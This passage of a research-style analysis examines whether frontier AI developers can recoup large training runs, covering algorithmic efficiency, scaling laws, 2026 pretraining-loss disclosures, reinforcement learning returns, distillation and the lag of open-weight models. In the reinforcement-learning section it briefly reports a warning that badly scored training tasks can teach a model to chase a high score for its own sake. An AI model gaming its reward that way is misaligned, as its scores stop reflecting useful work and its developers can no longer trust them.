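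Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than small developers have. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to better chips under Moore's law. But a single modern chip can do 10^16 operations within minutes, and training DeepSeek's V3 took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, easily enough to benefit from the Transformer. The difference they found is therefore much clearer between hobbyists and laboratories than between DeepSeek and OpenAI, and it gives investors little reason to think that scale alone will stop a well-funded competitor from catching up.

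### Compute or methods at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to work out how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from methods, including methods that only one company has. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

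log-odds of the score = constant + β × log(C) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures a company's own advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

Shared progress raised training efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period, centred on spring 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. This is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the historical rate. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Efficiency varied almost as much within companies, where a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

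For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They estimate that GPT-4.5, the top model of their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model of their first, and that this increase could account for the whole improvement. They find that better methods had their largest effects among less capable models. From January 2023 to the end of their data 26 months later, the compute needed to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Those falls are equivalent to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

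The same data set can produce nearly the whole range of published rates, depending on whose models it includes. Because there is a 41-fold spread within single companies, an analyst who looks only at the cheapest model to reach each level sees only the extreme end of a wide distribution. Some of those models are efficient because their developers found better methods, and others because they specialised in what the test covers.

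One of two weaknesses in the frontier result is the choice of test. GPT-4.5 has the top MMLU-Pro score in the last period, but it scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' broader scale, below o1 (2.28) and even the smaller o1-mini (2.16). OpenAI released both of these reasoning models before GPT-4.5. A study that takes GPT-4.5 as the frontier will miss much of what reinforcement learning achieved.

The other is that outsiders have to guess the compute of closed models. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A 5,000-fold increase puts GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which looks too high. If it is, the regression credits compute with gains that came from better methods. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look less efficient than it is, and Mertens and colleagues do find it less efficient than OpenAI's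 other models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar release from OpenAI. According to a detailed account in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it accounts for most of the growth in capability, and that a run's total compute has become a poor guide to how capable the model is. If research keeps getting more productive, he wrote, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

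Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models need. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

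Anthropic knows how much compute it used, so the figure deserves more trust than an outside estimate. The claim that algorithms accounted for most of the improvement is harder to check, and the company has a policy interest in it. Californian and New York laws use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25. Evidence that strong models can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP supports that argument.

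The word "most" also allows for large exceptions. In the same LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models below the threshold would then be Opus 4.5 to 4.8, possibly Opus 5, and presumably the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. Nesov guesses that the first Fable model took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods that became available after its pretraining cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. On those guesses, training a model to match it now would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement covers only released models, and the company uses stronger ones internally.

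If a laboratory distills a small model from a larger one, the small model's training compute can look low because it does not include the compute used to train the larger model. Outsiders cannot tell how many of Anthropic's models under 10^26 FLOP were trained this way.

### Whether both findings can be right

On a logarithmic scale, the share of growth in effective compute that comes from better methods is

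log(growth in efficiency) / (log(growth in efficiency) + log(growth in compute))

This share depends on how fast compute grew as much as on how fast methods improved:

| Case | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top MMLU-Pro models, 2023 to early 2025 | 5,000-fold | 7.5-fold | 19% |
| One year at the long-run trends | 4.1-fold | 3-fold | 44% |
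| Two years, from 4 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with efficiency rising 6-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 36-fold | 80% |

The top row uses Mertens and colleagues' figures, and the 4.1-fold growth in compute is an estimate for notable models, quoted by Gundlach and colleagues. The bottom row starts from Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 and ends at the ceiling that McCandlish gave for most of the 2026 Claude models. Both rows are imprecise, but they show that compute could have dominated up to early 2025 and methods afterwards, even if methods improved at a fairly steady rate throughout.

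The two accounts are harder to reconcile for the past few years, which Kaplan's claim covers and which overlap with the period that Mertens and colleagues studied. If public estimates of compute were too high for other closed models as well, the 80–90% is an overestimate. If Mythos and Fable took several times 10^26 FLOP, compute still contributed a good deal to Anthropic's strongest models. And where a method is worth more in a larger run, part of the gain exists only because methods improved and compute grew together, so an analyst can correctly attribute that part to either.

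Followers benefit under both accounts, because the compute needed to match last year's capability keeps falling at least as fast as the long-run trend, and probably several times faster for developers who aim at an existing target. The leaders' gains are less certain. If Kaplan is right, they too get most of their improvement from better methods, and the final run is cheaper than many people assumed. At an assumed rental price, DeepSeek V3's pretraining cost about $5.3 million for roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million.

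As with DeepSeek, the final run is only part of the cost. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic training text and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, likewise argues that much of Anthropic's recent speed comes from having more compute for experiments. The F that a leader has to recover therefore includes the cost of finding the method as well as the cost of the run that uses it. A follower who copies the method can skip most of the search, so a shift from larger runs to better algorithms may make a lead cheaper to create and easier to copy.

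## What more training compute still buys

The argument's second premise is that each further multiple of training compute yields a smaller improvement. Researchers have good evidence that this is true of pretraining loss. It is less clear for the abilities customers pay for, because a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, and because pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

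### The scaling law

Researchers usually describe the returns to pretraining with the formula

L = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the pretraining loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel. More compute can reduce the rest of the loss, k × C^(−a), where k sets its size and a sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

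In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues take E = 1.7, k = 1070 and a = 0.155 from earlier experiments, mainly DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70. The costs below assume the price per FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
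|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 | $16 million | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | $160 million | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | $1.6 billion | 1.770 | 0.030 |
| 10^28 | $16 billion | 1.749 | 0.021 |

The training run in each row costs ten times as much as the one above and brings 70% of the previous improvement, so the same reduction in loss costs about 14 times as much with each step down the table.

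The exponent is uncertain. OpenAI's 2020 scaling study implies a value of about 0.057, at which a tenfold increase in C removes only 12% of the removable loss. The formula also applies only to a fixed method and kind of text. A sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as a sixfold increase in C, removing about 24% of the removable loss at no extra cost per run.

Leading laboratories also don't try to get the lowest loss for their compute, although the formula assumes they do. Patel and Han say frontier models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla study recommends. Developers accept a somewhat higher loss in return for a smaller model, which is cheaper to run for customers and during reinforcement learning.

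### The thousand-dollar follower

Gundlach and colleagues use the formula to compare a leader with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP and which the paper treats as enough for a leading model in 2017. Each year, better chips provide 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The follower still spends $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader gets the same two gains and also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

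gap = k × C0^(−a) × (3.92^(−at) − 14^(−at))

where C0 is the initial 10^20 FLOP. The gap first widens, because the leader's loss falls faster. It narrows once the leader has removed most of what it can and the follower is still removing its own share. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (a × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

On these figures, the leader's advantage peaks at 0.20 in about 2020, then falls to 0.09 in 2027 and 0.01 in 2037. The leader's run would cost about $340 million in 2027, which is realistic, but over $100 trillion in 2037, roughly the annual output of the world economy. The advantage almost disappears even though the model assumes the leader can spend far more than is realistic.

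The date when the leader's advantage peaks depends on the starting point and the exponent. The paper puts the peak in the early to middle 2020s for a follower with the budget of GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019. With an exponent of 0.057, the advantage grows for about ten years before it starts to shrink.

The gap closes only because the follower benefits from everyone else's progress. If the follower's effective compute stopped growing, its loss would stop falling and the gap would keep widening. The paper assumes that a $1,000 run gets the same 2.8-fold annual gain from algorithms as the largest runs, although small runs may gain less. If the follower gained only twofold a year from better algorithms while the leader gained 2.8-fold, the gap would peak at about 0.28 in 2021 and still be about 0.16 in 2027.

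The assumption that the follower has to train its own model also works against it. The paper separately considers a user who only runs models and can pay one cent per million tokens. From the fall in inference prices, it estimates that the effective size of the model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, so the user catches up much sooner than the follower. Evidence from actual prices is consistent with this. On MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning that Mertens and colleagues used, the gap between the best model and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed. When the paper compares models by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the data are inconclusive and the gap may even be growing.

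The most important restriction is that both developers train their models on the same distribution of human text, and the paper judges the models by how well they predict it. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the models converge because predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, and models master the common ones before the rare ones as they get larger. They are unsure whether the result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own output, because such models can acquire skills that were not in their original training text. They make a similar exception for contests, where an opponent with more compute can look for situations that its rival handles badly.

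### From loss to usefulness

The same paper includes a formula for how much text it takes to detect a gap like 0.01. Suppose an ideal observer reads ordinary text, sees the probabilities that two models gave to each token, and wants to be 95% sure which model predicts better. The average number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. A gap of 0.20 takes 13 tokens. The gap projected for 2037, about 0.012, takes around 220, or a long paragraph. A software agent can write many thousands of tokens in one task, so even a gap that small gives the two models many chances to behave differently. The formula doesn't measure whether those differences would matter to anyone.

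A model can also learn a new skill with little change in its average loss. The paper gives the example of elementary arithmetic, where a model must learn the rules in order to predict a small set of tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by only 0.0023. That is about a tenth of the drop the scaling law predicts for the step from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, reports that the team that trained GPT-4.5 has a similar view, that small improvements in loss can change a model's behaviour disproportionately.

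To connect loss with test scores, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The leader's advantage on MMLU also grows and then shrinks, but it lasts longer if a task requires several right answers in a row. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there. It implies that even a perfect predictor of text would complete only 33% of five-step tasks (0.8 to the fifth power). The curve therefore leaves out the gains near 100% that matter most for long tasks.

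Those gains are the subject of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
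| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on each step can complete tasks ten times as long, so a customer who wants a whole job done could reasonably pay far more for it than for the earlier model. Its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one point, and someone looking only at that test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the knowledge and the plan needed for a task, so they only had to carry it out. The models looked up numbers in a supplied dictionary and kept a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, even where the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. Models were more likely to make a mistake when the preceding text contained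 their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did.

Even with this compounding, returns to compute still diminish. When errors are rare, task length, H, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. If the error rate fell by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, as the removable loss does, each increase would raise H by only 43%, and doubling H would take almost 90 times as much compute. Longer tasks can justify larger runs only if errors fall faster than average loss. The arithmetic example shows how that could happen in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can reduce errors on useful tasks directly.

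### The loss curves published in 2026

Outsiders had to infer the losses of closed models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token in a long text. A token given a 50% probability contributes 0.69, and one given 25% contributes 1.39.

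OpenAI measured its models' loss on code kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for Astra and 48% for the unreleased model.

Most of that fall came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about four to ten times, according to 机器之心.

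The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. He also points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to guess. A model with a loss of 0.86 per token would score 0.905 if the same text contained 5% fewer tokens, even though it predicted the text equally well. That could make OpenAI's progress up to 2024 look slower than it was, but it cannot explain a sharp fall in 2026 unless the company changed its tokens again.

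Ord's other objection was that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the three measures agreed closely. This makes the objection less worrying, but OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did.

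Anthropic's curve also steepened, which is the best reason to think the acceleration is at least partly real. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year in the first period and 0.043 in the second, so its pace only doubled. (Each slope is based on just two models, which makes it much less reliable than a fitted line.) As a percentage of the loss at the time, both companies improved by roughly 18% a year in 2026. Before that, Anthropic had improved by about 7% a year and OpenAI by only 2% or 3%. OpenAI's acceleration was therefore sevenfold in large part because its earlier progress was so slow.

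The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes that slowness to OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once, and then used chips it couldn't exploit earlier. The theory fits the flat stretch in the data. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the 2026 slope. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to the unreleased model in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.07 a year, roughly three times as fast as the old trend and less than half as fast as the new one.

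### What a loss curve leaves out

These curves plot loss against date. Raschka would also like to see loss plotted against training compute, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether loss fell because OpenAI used more compute or had better algorithms and training text.

The published losses don't determine how much effective compute grew. Under the scaling law, calculating that growth requires E, the loss that no amount of training can remove, and nobody has published E for OpenAI's code. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for the unreleased model. Assuming the exponent of 0.155, effective compute grew about 15-fold if E is 0.4 and about 220-fold if E is 0.6, and both values fit the published points equally well. At the historical rate of threefold a year, better methods would supply about 16-fold growth over those two and a half years. OpenAI would therefore have needed no extra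 compute if E is 0.4, and about 14 times as much if E is 0.6.

Anthropic's curve has the same gap, although the company's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that methods accounted for much of the improvement. The curves show that pretraining was still improving quickly at the end of 2026, which counts against the claim that it had reached a limit, but they don't show that a tenfold larger run had become a better purchase.

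### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss is useful within a laboratory. Kaplan writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit on development, and supports the objection by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many tests into one number, and on Epoch AI's version GPT-5 scores 150. These are some of his figures, as 机器之心 reports them:

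| Model | Developer | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
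| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons across the two companies.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tested what a larger pretraining run could achieve. It scored 10 points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4o, released nine months earlier, at a time when models that do not reason at length were gaining about 6 points a year. The larger run therefore did improve capability. Many people still took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scale had stopped working, because it scores 12 points lower than o3 despite predicting text better. OpenAI's own reasoning models reduced the extra profit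 that GPT-4.5 could earn, since o1 had already scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o without predicting text any better.

OpenAI has not said how large the run was, so the return per unit of compute cannot be calculated from this result. If all the gain came from compute and GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4o, a tenfold increase added about 10 points. If it used a hundred times as much, each tenfold increase added about 5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took more than a year to make that level of pretraining a regular part of its products.

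The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern in a simpler form. Over eight months, their score rose by 10.5 points while their loss stayed at 0.279. The later Anthropic models improved on both measures, but not in proportion. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points and loss fell by 0.002, while from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 4.8 points and loss fell by 0.011.

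The mismatch also appears in OpenAI's acceleration. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that ECI scores did not speed up in 2026 nearly as much as the fall in loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation METR's researchers have since suggested, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the reason, a forecast that converts the 2026 fall in loss directly into capability would be too optimistic about how fast models were becoming useful.

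### Returns to reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss barely differs between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so most of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 must come from something after pretraining. Kaplan uses the comparison to show that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. But o1 and o3 also use more compute for each question, because they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate.

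That study compared eight kinds of trend on four measures of capability, testing how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. On three of the four measures, the best trend was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

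The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and so reward correct ones. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for this measure, so it might have missed an acceleration. Still, the pattern suggests that returns to reinforcement learning are high where answers are easy to check and may be much lower elsewhere, which matters if customers want work that is hard to check.

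The open-weight models Ivanov studied allow a rough estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. Models from the closed laboratories might behave differently. If the result holds for them too, pretraining and everything that follows it have lately contributed about equally to progress, and a laboratory that could no longer afford better pretraining would then improve about half as fast.

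How long the other half can continue depends partly on how much of it was a one-time gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist looked at each laboratory separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. The natural explanation, according to nostalgebraist, is that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others credit Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, the faster pace is permanent, but there is no reason to expect another speed-up.

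Reinforcement learning also becomes more expensive to scale up as its share of the training cost grows. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about a twentieth of the chip-hours that V3 had needed. From that starting point, a developer can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and raise the total cost of the model by only 45%. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about four, and the one after that by almost nine. Laboratories could therefore expand reinforcement learning much faster than their budgets while it was a small part of the total, but once it is most of the total, a further tenfold increase costs nearly ten times as much, as it does in pretraining.

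Training with more compute also requires good tasks. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each a set of problems with a way of scoring the answers. Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake can teach a model to pursue a high score for its own sake, and that heavier training makes this worse. Beyond some point, extra compute on a badly scored task may raise the score while making the model less useful.

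So far there is little sign that the faster pace is fading. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, and its more recent estimate, quoted by Ivanov, is 16.6 points a year, higher than its earlier figure of 14. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model of November 2026 scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. But compute, methods and the number of training tasks all grew during these years, so the yearly gains do not show how much compute alone contributed. Investors know that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, has been worth paying for. They do not know what the next tenfold increase in its compute will add, because the companies have not published how much went into models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

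## How distillation and open-weight models erode a leader's advantage

The argument's third premise is that followers copy a leader's capability cheaply, which leaves the leader less time to recover the cost of a large training run. Their most direct method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If a follower then publishes its model's parameters, any company with enough chips can run the model and compete with the leader.

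### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next in a passage. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for each token as

loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The "temperature" τ can flatten both distributions, but the best students were trained with τ = 1, which leaves the distributions unchanged.

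Suppose a passage begins "She drank a cup of", and the teacher assigns "tea" a probability of 60%, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%. A student that assigns them 50%, 25% and 25% has a loss of 0.97. Matching the teacher exactly would reduce the loss to 0.90, the lowest possible value. The teacher's probabilities show the student in one example that coffee is three times as likely as water, while a model trained on ordinary text needs many similar passages to learn this because each passage has only one continuation.

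Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only its text, not the probabilities it assigned to each token. A follower can still collect the answers and train a student model on them as if people had written them. The loss for each token is −log p_S, where p_S is the probability the student assigns to that token. Most people call this distillation, although Epoch AI points out that the term is inaccurate. The answers give the student worked solutions to hard problems, which are scarce on the web.

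Distillation doesn't take much text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, those tokens would cost $60,000.

### How far a student can follow its teacher

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that a student's loss depends on its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only by changing the teacher's loss.

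Distillation beats ordinary training under two conditions. First, the student's compute must stay below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always catches up given enough text and compute. Second, the teacher must already exist or have other uses. A developer that has to train a teacher just to produce one student would do better to train the student directly with all its compute. A follower that copies a commercial model meets the second condition because another company has already paid to train the teacher.

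A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student can no longer imitate the teacher and the student's loss gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. In the fitted law, an ideal student with unlimited text ends up with the same loss as its teacher. Some students in the experiments predicted text better than their teachers, but a follower needs a lot of its own compute to go well beyond the teacher's level.

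These experiments used full probabilities and small models, and they measured only pretraining loss. Epoch AI's figures for R1 show what happens to reasoning when the student learns from answers. The students are versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics), % | MATH (easier mathematics), % | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science), % |
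|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Judged on MATH alone, the 7-billion-parameter student seems to have almost caught up. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tests, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation would narrow that gap without closing it.

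### The lag in months

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag. If the lag is four months, the best open-weight model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. Because the lag compares models already released, it cannot show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead.

Open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities. That lag equals 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. At the price per FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3, K2.5's training compute would cost about $9 million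 and GPT-5's about $106 million.

The lag is longer on tests that developers have not seen and on long tasks. Two models with several independent evaluations show this. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. These are their lags in months:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Public composite index | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 | 5 |
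| Broad US government assessment | 6 | 8 |
| Long simulated cyberattack | just under 7 | more than 7 |

The top row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The cybersecurity results come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The broad assessments are by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre.

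CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond, scoring 91.4% to Mythos Preview's 92.9%, but fell far behind on PortBench, scoring 41.7% to 80.1%. PortBench is an unpublished test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test. The gap is smaller on GPQA partly because that test has become too easy to separate strong models.

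Another part is that developers aim at tests they can see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from around May 2026, covered 17 tests and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score threshold. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Some of the extra lag may be spurious, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The spread in efficiency within companies, which Mertens and colleagues measured as 41-fold on a broad test, widens to 186-fold on a mathematics test, another sign of specialisation.

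Whether the lag is growing depends on the test. The same 17-test analysis found that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, slightly less than the 2026 average. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leader pulls ahead with a breakthrough and the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, a small lag at the end of a cycle is a poor predictor of the next lead.

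### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion parameters on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking while costing 40% less. Cross's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that K3 achieved that score at about a fifth of the cost of Fable 5, which was then five weeks old and scored 60.

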